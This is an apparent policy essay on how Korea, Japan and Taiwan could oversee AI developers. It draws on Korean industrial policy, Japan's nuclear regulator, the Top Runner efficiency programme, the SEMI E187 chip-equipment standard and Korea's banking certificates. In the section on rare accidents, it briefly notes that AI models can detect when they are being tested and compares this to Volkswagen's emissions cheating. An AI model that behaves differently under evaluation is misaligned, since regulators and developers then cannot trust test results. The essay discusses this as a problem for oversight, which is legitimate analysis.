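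The punishment is the least well documented part of the bargain. Cherif and colleagues write that the planning board punished carmakers for poor export numbers, but they don't give an example of a carmaker that lost its support because it missed a target. The board had forced Kia out of passenger cars a year before the targets began, which shows that the state could act against a large firm, but not that it did so based on measured performance.

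Amsden's evidence on performance is broader. She spent almost ten years studying more than thirty big Korean businesses, along with small machine tool firms in Taiwan, and found their performance generally impressive on physical measures such as reject rates and wasted materials. She acknowledged that corruption was pervasive and that no firm could become large without supporting the government, but thought that poor performers were still generally punished. The World Bank, which was more sceptical of industrial policy, concluded in *The East Asian Miracle* (1993) that selective intervention succeeded only where governments could set and monitor performance criteria.

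### Companies too large to punish

The political scientist David Kang argues in *Crony Capitalism* (2002) that the Korean state and its conglomerates were mutual hostages, and he rejects the idea that the state disciplined them. The conglomerates depended on loans from state-owned banks, so the government could ruin any of them. But by 1975 the twenty largest produced almost 15% of the economy outside farming, so ruining one would have put people out of work, hurt the banks and endangered the government. This kept both sides from taking too much, but neither had much reason to insist on efficiency.

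Kang's best evidence is the 1972 rescue of indebted firms. By early that year, many firms could not repay their curb-market debts. The head of the main business federation met Park twice in June, and in August an emergency decree froze those loans and gave firms five years to repay them after a three-year pause. The firms with the heaviest debts benefited most, and Kang thinks these were the worst managed.

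The state did sometimes destroy a conglomerate. Kukje was the seventh largest, with 38,000 employees, when its chairman offended President Chun Doo-hwan by refusing to give enough to organisations the president favoured. In 1985 the government cut off Kukje's loans and had its cheques refused, and the group was bankrupt within weeks. The government was disciplining Kukje for disloyalty rather than poor performance.

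Kang and Cherif and colleagues tell the story of the car industry very differently.

| Event | Cherif and colleagues | Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation of 1980–81 | The board forced Kia out of passenger cars | The order to merge Hyundai's and Daewoo's car businesses failed |
| Samsung's entry in 1994 | The industry was mature enough for more competition | Samsung had promised a factory near Pusan, President Kim Young-sam's political base |
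| Export figures | Difficult to falsify | A conglomerate employee told Kang in 1993 that his office made them up |

The two accounts of 1980–81 are compatible. The government imposed its decision on Kia, which it allowed back into passenger cars in 1987, but could not make two larger conglomerates merge. On Samsung, later events support Kang, since the company spent more than $1 billion on the venture and sold only about 60,000 cars, mostly to its own employees. A company could inflate the export figures it gave the Bank of Korea, but not the number of its cars on American roads, so exports were hard to fake only if officials checked the company's figures against another source.

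The weaknesses Kang describes became obvious in 1997. Hanbo Steel collapsed that January after borrowing more than $6 billion with the help of bribes, and investigators could not account for over $1 billion of it. Kia followed in the summer, owing 9.5 trillion won, more than five times its equity. About 18,000 suppliers employing 550,000 workers depended on it. In December the International Monetary Fund arranged a $57 billion rescue for Korea, its largest until then.

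Kang attributes the crisis to a decades-old relationship, but the economists Ha-Joon Chang, Hong-Jae Park and Chul Gyue Yoo argued in *Interpreting the Korean Crisis* (1998) that the government had by then dismantled the controls that once kept borrowing in check. The government had also merged the planning board into the finance ministry in 1994. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether discipline worked in 1982, but it shows that the discipline did not continue once the institutions that applied it were gone.

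Amsden's evidence supports the claim that Korean firms became good at making things, and Kang's supports the claim that political connections often decided which firms got money and which were rescued. Both can be true because connections in Seoul couldn't win a firm customers abroad. Foreign buyers kept rejecting bad products even when the ministry was afraid to penalize the firms that made them. With AI safety, there may be no one else to penalize bad work if the ministry doesn't.

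### Accidents are too rare to count

Officials could read a firm's export return every month, but serious accidents are too rare to judge an AI developer by in the same way. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. A ministry that at first thinks a developer equally likely to be either would, after five years without an accident, be only 55% sure that it is the careful one. The ministry would need more than 70 accident-free years to be 95% sure. Developers also replace their models every few months, so much of the record would concern products no longer in use.

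A regulator therefore has to rely on tests and minor incidents, which are more frequent, but the company usually runs the tests and keeps the incident records. The company's summary of this evidence may reveal little, for the reasons given in the biased-expert model. Outside tests can also mislead. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted, and researchers discovered the problem only by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, even when nobody designed them to.

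Korea can still discipline a national champion when outsiders can check its work. The science ministry supported teams in a government contest to develop national AI models and required them to build the models themselves. Naver had published its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outside developers compared them with those of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that the part that processes images was nearly identical. The ministry dropped Naver from the contest in January 2026 for failing the originality requirement. This is close to what Amsden described, because the condition was clear, outsiders could measure whether Naver met it, and Naver lost support when it didn't. But the condition was about where the technology came from, and no equally simple comparison would show whether a model is safe.

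### What Korea's ministry can do to a developer

Under Article 40 of the AI Basic Act, the minister of science and ICT can demand records from a company and send officials to its premises if the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. The Act does not explicitly grant a right to run independent tests on a company's model.

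In an overview for the Stimson Center, Lee lists four breaches that can lead to the maximum fine of 30 million won: a leak of sensitive information by a member of the national AI committee, a foreign company's failure to appoint a local representative, failure to tell users that a service relies on high-impact or generative AI, and disobeying the minister's order. Poor risk management is not on the list, so a developer that had never assessed its model's risks would be fined only if the ministry investigated, ordered it to assess them and it refused.

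A company with Naver's revenue takes in 30 million won, Korea's maximum fine, in less than two minutes. The EU can fine companies up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for neglecting their duties on high-risk systems. That is hundreds of times Korea's maximum. It is a fairer comparison than Lee's, which uses the EU's 35 million euro maximum for banned uses of AI, because Korea's Act doesn't ban any uses.

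During the grace period on fines, which lasts until at least January 2027, the ministry has also suspended investigations, except in extreme cases such as a death, a serious violation of human rights or damage on a national scale. Suspending investigations matters more than suspending fines, because an investigation is how the ministry would learn that a company's account of its safety is wrong. The exceptions let the ministry investigate only after severe harm has occurred, when discovering that a company's tests were inadequate is least useful.

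The government had practical reasons for the delay. Businesses said they needed more time to prepare, and at least one legislator proposed postponing the law until January 2029. Lee notes that the EU was having trouble keeping to its own timetable. Lee (2025) also reports, in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, that officials said openly they would put promotion before regulation. A grace period is reasonable when companies receive the final guidelines on the day the law takes effect. But the government could have suspended fines while continuing to investigate, which would have given officials a year of practice at reading company records.

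Civic groups objected to the scope of the rules as well as the delay. They pointed to the robot dogs at Hyundai Steel's Dangjin plant, which critics said were a tool for monitoring workers. Such surveillance would probably not count as high-impact AI, because the draft generally excluded systems that pose no direct danger to life or physical safety. Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network complained that the Act has no equivalent of the EU's bans, such as the one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The National Human Rights Commission warned that the decree was unclear enough to leave loopholes.

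The penalties look especially odd beside those in other Korean laws. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. As Lee explains in the Stimson Center overview, the Act would only have required xAI to label the results or face a fine of up to 30 million won. A person who makes a sexual deepfake intending to distribute it faces a fine of up to about 50 million won, as well as prison.

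Korea has fined a leading AI developer far more than the AI Basic Act allows, under a different law. In August 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won, roughly 4,500 times the Act's maximum, over a data breach that affected some 23 million customers. The privacy law allows penalties of up to 3% of revenue, and the commission that enforces it is not responsible for developing the telecoms industry.

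Larger fines can, however, discourage companies from reporting incidents. In their February 2026 AI action plan, the Ministry of Science and ICT and the presidential AI council said that companies report only some of the hacking incidents they suffer, mainly because reporting carries risks, including penalties of up to 100 billion won and damage to a company's image. They proposed reducing the penalty for companies that let outside researchers look for weaknesses and report them. The same approach would suit AI incidents, with a small penalty for an accident the company reports promptly and a very large one for an accident it hides. The Act's single low maximum fine leaves almost no room to distinguish the two.

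### The ministry as promoter and inspector

The action plan also gives the science ministry many jobs. It leads on 121 of the plan's 326 recommendations, while the next ministry, education, leads on 32. It is supposed to acquire at least 50,000 advanced chips for training and running AI by the end of 2028. By the end of 2026, it is supposed to found a national institute for superintelligence and set up continuous checks on the national AI models. The ministry will therefore be checking models that it has paid for and promised to the public.

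One argument for keeping these jobs together is that reciprocity depended on the same government being able to give support and take it away. A developer would worry much more about losing several thousand chips than about a fine of 30 million won, and a separate regulator would have no chips to withhold. But a trade official who exposed weak exports was helping the policy succeed, whereas a science official who exposed an unsafe national model would be delaying their own ministry's project. The ministry could keep control of the chips but make their delivery depend on tests run by someone else.

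Some of the plan's other checks would be more independent. The National Intelligence Service is to build a permanent facility by mid-2027 where private security firms and ethical hackers can attack AI systems used by public bodies. An intelligence agency has little interest in selling Korean models, but it is unlikely to publish much of what it finds.

The ministry's newest guidance relies on companies to check themselves. In August 2026 it announced national AI ethics principles with no sanctions and promised checklists for each sector. An industry official said that developers obviously had to do these things anyway (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*).

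### Who can test a model

Korea's AI Safety Institute, which studies risks and develops tests, opened in November 2024 with plans for about 30 staff. It is part of ETRI, which develops AI itself and depends heavily on science ministry funding. The institute's staff may well be able to tell a good evaluation from a bad one, but they can't make a company undergo one. The power to investigate companies belongs to the minister.

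Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, is in a similar position. It belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to METI, and had roughly 30 staff in late 2025. In December 2025, the government said it would double that number and eventually aim for about 200, about the size of Britain's AI Security Institute, which receives about £66 million a year. More staff would help the institute design tests and read company reports, but developers would still decide what to show it.

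Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance. When the Grok images appeared, the Cabinet Office asked X, the social network that hosts the chatbot, to make improvements. Such requests resemble MITI's old administrative guidance, but the government no longer has the control over import licences and foreign currency that used to make firms comply. A Japanese developer that wants public money might still take a request seriously, but an American one has less reason to.

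Taiwan has no separate safety institute. The digital ministry's evaluation centre tests products that developers bring to it, and the AI Basic Act gives nobody the power to compel a private developer to take part. The science council, the lead authority under the Act, also funds research and promotes technology. Taiwan could draw on ITRI's engineers for more testing capacity, so the legal power to use that capacity is probably harder to obtain.

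| | Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public tester | AI Safety Institute, within ETRI | AI Safety Institute, within a METI agency | The digital ministry's evaluation centre |
| Can the tester compel a developer to submit a model? | No | No | No |
| Can officials demand a company's records under the general AI law? | Yes, if they suspect a breach or receive a complaint | No, they can only ask for cooperation | No |
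| Maximum fine for companies under that law | 30 million won, suspended for at least a year | None | None |
| Does the lead authority also promote AI? | Yes | Yes, the government as a whole does both | Yes |

Other laws fill some of the gaps, as the SK Telecom case shows, and bank and medical device regulators in all three countries can refuse a product. But none of the three has a testing body that can require access to a general-purpose model, which is what company safety frameworks mostly cover. If one of these governments adopted a developer's framework as its template, it would have little way to check whether the developer's tests worked.

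### How Japan separated nuclear safety from promotion

Japan has tried to make a captured regulator independent. NISA, the nuclear regulator that failed at Fukushima, was part of the industry ministry, METI, which also promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 Japan replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission attached to the environment ministry but legally independent in its decisions. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms, with parliament's consent.

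The reform changed the regulator's powers as well as its place in government. Operators had previously prepared for severe accidents largely voluntarily. Standards that took effect in July 2013 made this compulsory and required plants to prepare for a long blackout. They also applied to existing reactors, so an operator could no longer rely on its plant having met the rules when it was built. In 2014 the authority absorbed a technical body with several hundred specialists, which reduced its dependence on the utilities' engineers. Since 2020 its inspectors have been able to go anywhere in a plant at any time.

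No reactor in Japan operated from September 2013 until August 2015. By the end of 2025, operators had applied to run 27 reactors under the new standards, including two still under construction.

| Position at the end of 2025 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Passed the authority's review | 18 |
| Of these, restarted | 14 |
| Still under review | 8 |
| Refused | 1 |

The authority's only refusal came in November 2024, when it rejected Tsuruga 2 because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor building. But the authority has been stricter than a single refusal suggests. Operators chose to scrap eleven older reactors outside Fukushima, partly because upgrading them would have cost too much. Tomari 3, in Hokkaido, waited twelve years for approval. Courts and local governments also caused some of the delay, since courts stopped some reactors and local governments were slow to agree to others.

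The authority has also acted against powerful companies after approving their plants. In 2019 it refused to extend a deadline for building anti-terrorism facilities, and Kyushu Electric had to shut down both reactors at Sendai the following year. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, because of security failures, and it kept the order in place until December 2023. This is a substantial change from NISA, which had been reluctant to impose anything on TEPCO that TEPCO opposed.

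Outside assessments mostly find the authority more independent than its predecessor. The political scientist Florentine Koppenborg concludes in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023) that it resisted pressure from the industry and the government, and that its standards made restarting nuclear power slower and more expensive. In 2016, a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency praised the authority's independence and openness but found that it needed more skilled staff and better inspections. Neither assessment measures capture directly. The authority's record of refusals and shutdowns is stronger evidence, because a captured regulator would have had little reason to impose them.

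That independence has since come under pressure. The 2012 reform was meant to stop officials from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, but people from METI still reached senior posts in the authority's secretariat. In 2022 secretariat staff met privately with METI officials about letting reactors run for more than 60 years, before the commissioners had asked them to work on it. The commissioners approved the rule changes in February 2023 by four votes to one. The geologist Ishiwatari Akira dissented, arguing that no new scientific or technical finding justified the change. Parliament then moved the limit on a reactor's operating life from the authority's law to one that METI administers.

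Even an independent regulator with good engineers can be misled about a company's data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric disclosed that it might have manipulated earthquake calculations for its Hamaoka nuclear plant. It had told the regulator that it ran sets of 20 simulations and used the one closest to the average. In some cases staff had apparently picked the result they wanted first, then chosen the other 19 so that the average came out close to it. The regulator had broadly accepted the company's earthquake estimate in 2023, and began to investigate only after a tip-off in 2025. It suspended its review of both reactors, which it could do because they still needed its permission to run.

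## Why some jointly drafted standards last and others freeze

Japan's guideline on reactor blackouts stayed in force from 1990 until the Fukushima accident in 2011, so a long life is poor evidence that a safety rule is any good. Firms may follow a standard for decades because it works. But a standard has frozen if it survives only because the law requires it, because every supplier has built its products around it, or because nobody with the power to change it suffers from its faults.

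Two standards that companies helped write, one Japanese and one Taiwanese, have kept up with their technology so far. Korea's digital certificate system did not, and its effects have outlasted the law that created it.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan has had energy efficiency standards for appliances since about 1980. Officials settled most of the early ones by negotiating with manufacturers and seldom revised them. These standards produced too little improvement. In 1997 Japan hosted the Kyoto climate conference and accepted a target for cutting emissions. Parliament revised the energy conservation law the following year, and the Top Runner programme began in 1999.

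Under the programme, officials identify the most efficient model on sale in each category and base every manufacturer's next target on its performance. Manufacturers then have four to eight years to meet that target, according to the United Nations' *Top Runner Program*. After that, officials can review the market again and set a new target.

Suppose three companies sell televisions of the same size that use 100, 120 and 150 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The target becomes 100, or slightly less if technology is likely to improve. Each company has to meet the target on average across all the sets it sells, so it can keep selling a 120 model if it also sells enough sets that use 80. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *Top Runner Programme* that Japan, unlike other countries, does not bar products that miss the standard from the market.

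METI sets the targets on the advice of a committee, which has a separate subcommittee for each type of product. The members include academics, consumer representatives and people from the industry, and manufacturers supply much of the data. Even with the best product as the benchmark, members have to decide which products belong in the same category, which models are too unusual to count, and how much further progress to expect. For example, the officials and experts who set the car targets for 2015 left out hybrids, which few people were buying at the time.

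Manufacturers on these subcommittees share an interest in lenient targets, but the one with the best product also gains if its rivals have to match it. Honda was in a similar position before the 1978 emission limits. A rule that starts from the best product makes it harder for other makers to claim that a target is impossible, because a competitor already sells something that meets it.

The ministry can publicly name a maker that misses its target, then order it to improve and fine it up to 1 million yen if it doesn't. *Energy Efficiency Standards for Japanese Appliances* (2006) calls these penalties "quite weak" but argues that official punishment would seriously damage a manufacturer's reputation. Shoppers can also see from a label whether a product meets the standard.

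ECCJ's *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006) compares the first results with the original forecasts. ECCJ (the Energy Conservation Center, Japan) promotes energy saving, so it has an interest in good results. The table adds later figures from a presentation to an energy group of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies.

| Product | Period | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
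| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

The percentages do not all measure the same thing. For air conditioners, they measure cooling or heating per unit of electricity, so a 67.8% improvement means using about 40% less electricity for the same job.

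Critics have complained that targets agreed with the industry were too easy, and the refrigerator figures support them. Makers achieved nearly twice the expected improvement in the first period and slightly more than twice in the second. Either the forecasters were very cautious both times, or the makers knew they could do better than they said. The air conditioner figures suggest the opposite. The first target was demanding because the best model in 1997 was far ahead of the average, and the industry only just beat the forecast. Small wall-mounted units then fell short in the second period, perhaps because the makers had already made the cheapest improvements.

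The refrigerator test was also flawed. It greatly understated how much electricity refrigerators used in people's homes, so Japan changed it in 2006. Some of the measured improvement up to then may therefore have reflected better test results rather than lower electricity use at home. But anyone can check a refrigerator by plugging it into a meter, and the gap between the official figures and household bills eventually forced a correction.

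Efficiency would have improved somewhat without the programme, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain the programme caused. The comparison with Japan's earlier standards is more persuasive, because the ministry and the manufacturers were largely the same before and after 1999, but the targets now followed the market. However, the Kyoto commitment also gave the government a new reason to be strict, which may explain part of the difference.

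The programme has at least avoided freezing. According to the IEA, it has grown from about ten products to 31, and in 2022 officials reset the targets for wall-mounted air conditioners, with deadlines in the 2027 and 2029 financial years. Its main limitation is that it can only spread technology that is already on sale. The 1978 emission limits were more ambitious because they required cars that no company had yet brought to market.

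### A security standard led by the customer

In August 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's factories after staff connected a new machine to the network without checking it for malware. The company had to stop production at several plants and initially estimated the cost at about 3% of its revenue for the quarter.

Chip-making machines are especially exposed to this kind of attack. Each contains ordinary computers, which may run an old version of Windows for as long as the machine lasts, and a chipmaker cannot safely update them without the supplier's help. TSMC could protect its own network, but it needed its suppliers to build safer machines.

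The result was SEMI E187, a security standard for chip factory equipment. SEMI is an international trade body whose members include chipmakers' suppliers. According to SEMI, Leon Chang of TSMC and Ares Cho of ITRI, Taiwan's semi-public research institute, led the task force that developed the standard. SEMI published it in mid-January 2022, the first time its Taiwan branch had led work on an international standard (SEMI, 2022).

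According to Padmanabhan's *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance*, SEMI E187 has 12 core requirements, which cover a machine's operating system, network connections, malware protection and the records it keeps for security staff. These are a minimum, so a chipmaker can still ask its suppliers for more.

Buyers began promoting E187 almost immediately. Wu's *Summary Highlights for SEMI Taiwan Standards Activities* reports that in July 2022 the chipmaker PSMC and the packaging company ASE hosted sessions for their staff and equipment suppliers, with 160 participants in all. TSMC and SEMI started work on a supplier guide the same year. Wu's *Highlights from Cybersecurity Standards Webinar* reports that Taiwan's economics ministry also joined TSMC at a SEMI webinar to encourage adoption.

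In TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers*, broadcast in August 2026, the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, said the government had worked with SEMI and TSMC on the standard and required manufacturers across the chip supply chain to meet certain security standards. E187 has thus become a regulatory template that a national champion helped write.

There is good evidence that companies use SEMI E187. Cho's *Expanding on Taiwan's SEMI E187 Development* reports that it was SEMI's second best-selling standard in both 2022 and 2023. Cho helped write the standard, but sales are easy to count. Suppliers have also submitted products for outside checks. Industry Asia Pacific's *Semiconductor networking meets E187 cybersecurity standard* describes network equipment that a laboratory of the testing company SGS confirmed was compliant.

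There is much less evidence that the standard works. A chipmaker that buys the document, or even a certified machine, may still suffer an infection. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare infections from machines that meet E187 with infections from older ones, and chipmakers are reluctant to publish such figures. TSMC can make the comparison privately, and would have good reason to demand changes if certified machines kept bringing viruses into its plants.

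That gives TSMC a different interest from that of a company that writes rules for its own product. A weak standard would hurt TSMC, because it loses money when a supplier's machine is insecure. If anything, it has a reason to ask for too much, because the suppliers pay for the work. But suppliers will try to recover their costs by raising prices, which weakens that incentive. Small equipment makers may find the cost harder to bear than large ones, but TSMC has no obvious reason to want fewer suppliers.

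The arrangement protects people whose interests match TSMC's, such as its shareholders and the customers waiting for chips, but not necessarily anyone else. E187's adoption is impressive, but the standard is less than five years old and has not yet been through a major change in technology.

### Korea's digital certificates

Korea's Digital Signature Act of 1999 was meant to let people sign contracts and move money online. It gave special legal status to electronic signatures backed by a certificate from a government-licensed authority. A customer proved their identity once, usually at a bank, and received a certificate and a secret key as files on their computer. To approve a transfer, the customer typed a password to unlock the key, and software used the key to sign the transaction.

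This system was advanced for its time and needed software that browsers did not have. American export rules limited the strength of encryption in browsers sold abroad. A Korean government agency had developed a stronger cipher, SEED, with the help of local experts, but foreign browsers did not support it. Banks therefore gave customers plug-ins, mostly built with Microsoft's ActiveX, which worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows.

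The United States relaxed its export rules in January 2000, so the original reason for the plug-ins disappeared within a year. By then Korean banks and security companies had built their services around the plug-ins. Over the next few years, financial regulators made the certificates compulsory for internet banking and for online card purchases above 300,000 won, and one of the licensed authorities belonged to the banks.

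The rule required banks to use a particular kind of certificate, when it could have required them to keep fraud below a certain level. Banks could not switch to a safer or simpler way to identify customers, even though malware could copy the certificate files from a computer. Keeping the certificates also let a bank tell a court that it had done what the regulator required. Customers bore the inconvenience and some of the losses, and had no say in the design.

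The method also tied Korea to Microsoft's products. Koreans who used a Mac or a browser other than Internet Explorer often could not bank online. Microsoft itself left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015. WIPI had a similar effect on phones.

Change came slowly and from outside the industry. In March 2014 President Park Geun-hye complained that Chinese fans of a Korean television drama could not buy the heroine's coat from Korean online shops because the shops required the certificates. Regulators dropped the requirement for card purchases that year and for other electronic payments in 2015. In May 2020 parliament voted to remove the certificates' special legal status, effective that December. The licensed authorities then renamed their certificates and kept issuing them, in competition with those from companies such as Kakao and Naver.

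### The software that outlived the law

Banks had also made customers install other security programs, such as ones meant to stop criminals recording customers' keystrokes. When browsers stopped supporting plug-ins, the vendors rewrote these as separate programs that run in the background and communicate with the bank's website, a change the security researcher Wladimir Palant describes in *South Korea's online security dead end* (2023). Some banks were still distributing the old version of one application while others expected the new one, so customers could have the program installed and still be told it was missing.

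The new design kept the central weakness of the plug-ins. Browsers normally run each website in a sandbox, a restricted area that stops it from reading files or controlling the computer. Korean security programs work outside the sandbox because they need deeper access, so a flaw in one may give a malicious website the same access.

In 2023 North Korean hackers exploited such flaws. *Too Much of a Good Thing*, by Yun, Jeong and colleagues, explains that the attacks led researchers from three Korean universities and the security company Theori to examine the programs. They found 19 vulnerabilities across seven programs and presented the results in 2025. Some of the flaws could let an attacker record a victim's typing, which several of the programs are meant to prevent. Others could let an attacker run code on the computer, intercept its traffic or steal the private keys that certificates depend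 on. The developers fixed all the flaws the team reported.

The team also surveyed 400 people, matched to the Korean population by age and gender. Of these, 97% had installed the programs for banking, and 59% did not understand what the programs did. Because surveys rely on memory, the researchers also examined the computers of 48 other people. They found an average of nine security programs on each, and many of the computers had versions from 2022 or earlier. A developer's fix does little for customers if their bank never prompts them to install it.

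Finding flaws in a program does not show that it does more harm than good. To show that, the researchers would have needed to know how much fraud the programs prevented and how much would occur if banks used other methods. Two of the researchers work at a company that sells security services, though the others' universities have no such stake. Palant had independently found serious problems in similar programs, so the team is unlikely to have just picked a bad sample.

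KAIST's *In South Korea mandatory financial security software becomes a backdoor* calls Korea the only country that makes people install government-approved security software to use online financial and public services. In their presentation, Yun and colleagues compare it with China's Green Dam filter and Kazakhstan's Qaznet certificate, which either had to be withdrawn by the authorities or were blocked by outsiders. The comparison is loose, because those were mainly tools of censorship and surveillance. But browser makers could block Kazakhstan's certificate because it worked through their browsers, and they have less control over a separate program that a bank tells its customers to install.

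The 2020 repeal therefore came too late to undo the whole system. The legal requirement had already created an industry of security vendors, shaped the habits of bank staff and accustomed the public to installing whatever a bank's website required. Companies may keep practices they built around a rule for years after a ministry repeals it.

### Conditions for a lasting standard

The three standards differ in at least four ways that could explain their results.

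| | Top Runner | SEMI E187 | Korea's certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers if the standard is poor | Households, through their bills, and everyone affected by climate change | Chipmakers, one of which co-led the drafting | Bank customers |
| What moves the target | The best product on sale at each review | A decision by SEMI's members | Nothing, until regulators or parliament changed the rules |
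| Who can measure the result | Anyone with the product and a meter | Laboratories can check a machine, but few outsiders learn of infections | Outside researchers, though they had to take the software apart |
| What the rule fixes | A level of efficiency | The protections a machine must have | One kind of certificate and, in practice, one kind of software |

It helps when the people who write a rule also suffer if it fails, but this is not essential. Refrigerator makers do not pay their customers' electricity bills, yet Top Runner still produced large efficiency gains. A target that rose automatically and a test that outsiders could repeat probably made up for the makers' lack of a personal stake. E187 has no target that rises automatically, and depends instead on a powerful customer noticing when the standard fails.

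A standard can also work with a fixed target. Japan's 1978 limit on nitrogen oxides was a single number, and it cut emissions because it was easy to check and left carmakers free to choose their technology. Fixing a method seems more dangerous than fixing a number, because a compulsory method can make a better alternative illegal. A fixed number can become too easy to meet, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing better.

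These three cases don't prove a rule, because they were chosen for their well-known outcomes and are too few to separate four possible causes. The need for compatibility is also a good rival explanation for the freezing. Banks, shops and customers all had to use compatible certificates, so no one could easily leave the system on their own, and WIPI had the same problem. Refrigerators, by contrast, don't have to meet the same standard as each other to work. If compatibility explains the freezing, AI safety rules may be less at risk, since one developer can change how it tests a model without asking the others to follow.

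A fixed national way of making rules does not explain the difference, because Korea and Japan have each produced opposite results. Korea froze its certificates for two decades but dropped WIPI after four years. Japan's energy standards were ineffective until the same ministry made them work.

### Korea reopens its AI law

Korea's AI Basic Act is in no immediate danger of freezing. By the end of March 2026, two months after it came into force, the science ministry had set up a 50-person study group to propose changes. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026), the group has one division for academic and legal specialists, one for industry, and one for civil society. Each division discusses the law separately, and then the whole group tries to reconcile their views.

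In September, a drafting team started turning the results into legal text. It includes leading members of the three divisions, because the organisers felt written minutes would not convey everything people meant. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) handles the team's day-to-day work. The team is also looking at newer subjects, including AI agents and robots, and at amendments already before parliament.

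NIA is considering two or more versions of the same article where the divisions disagree sharply. This would improve on a single agreed draft, because officials would see what each side wanted. Civil society also gets a division of its own, whereas users have only two seats on Japan's panel. But this does not guarantee it influence, and the ministry still decides what to send to parliament.

The ministry planned to put forward its proposals in the last quarter of 2026. In the meantime, the Act has changed in smaller ways. The amendment that took effect in July also provided for support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily. On 13 October the cabinet approved another amendment, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대* (2026). From April 2027, organisations that create AI training data through government projects will have to share it through a public site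 called AI Hub, with exceptions for trade secrets, personal data, copyright and national security. The reported changes would help universities and small companies that cannot collect such data themselves, but they do not alter the safety duties.

Members of Korea's parliament proposed nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The table lists five.

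| Sponsor | What the bill would do | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Make operators set an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems | New duty |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety | New oversight |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Treat AI that strongly affects workers' tasks, postings or personnel decisions as high-impact | More systems covered |
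| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling | Lighter duty |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Have developers add labels that machines can read and service providers add labels that people can see | Duty divided by role |

Kim Sung-won's bill is the most relevant to powerful models. It would let the government act on the danger a model poses, even if the model falls below the Act's training-compute threshold. But the power to designate dangerous models is useful only if officials can tell which ones are dangerous, and the AI Safety Institute still cannot require developers to submit models for testing.

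At a meeting on 6 November chaired by Ha Jung-woo, the presidential AI council adopted principles for future AI legislation that set a general direction for all these proposals (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under these principles, ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones and clarify companies' current duties before adding more. But they should legislate quickly if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle.

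The council had reason to want some order, because members of parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. But the council's principles require anyone who wants a new safety duty to show that the danger has become real and that current law is inadequate. This will be hard for rare accidents, because there may be no clear evidence of the danger until one happens.

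### Changing the law without knowing whether it works

Top Runner bases its next target on a product already on sale, so the target can normally only get stricter. The AI Basic Act's frequent amendments instead depend on who persuades the ministry and parliament, so they can weaken the law as easily as strengthen it.

Korea is also revising the Act before learning much from it. The ministry has suspended fines and almost all investigations, so it has few results of its own to work from. The Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries, the main lobby for big business, asked for 19 changes to the Act on 29 October. It also reports that companies were still waiting for the final text of two ministry notices, one on high-impact duties, published in draft in March, and one on the safety of high-performance AI, published in draft in July. Nobody can yet say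 whether those rules are too strict or too weak, because they are not in force.

Some of the federation's requests would make the Act clearer. The federation wants parliament to narrow the definition of generative AI, which might currently cover systems that only produce a score or a probability. It wants examples of AI tools for drug research that fall outside the high-impact rules. It also asks that a firm be responsible for the risk if it turns a general business tool into a high-impact service, which is close to what the ministry's guideline already says.

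The request about in-house systems would do more to reduce the Act's reach. The federation wants to separate AI that companies use only for their own work from services for outside customers, and to treat systems shared between affiliates as internal if they meet security requirements. A chaebol can have dozens of affiliates and many thousands of employees, and a system they all use would count as internal. The exemption would not cover high-impact systems, so its effect depends heavily on how narrowly officials define high impact.

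The earlier cases suggest that two further requests from the federation would have opposite effects. Developers currently only have to try to give the companies that use their AI the information they need. The federation wants to make this compulsory, so that developers would have to hand over their plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers would then be in a position similar to TSMC's, as customers with a reason to demand a safe product and the documents to judge it. In return, the federation wants to end the requirement that companies publish how they carry out their high-impact duties, arguing that much of the content is confidential technology.

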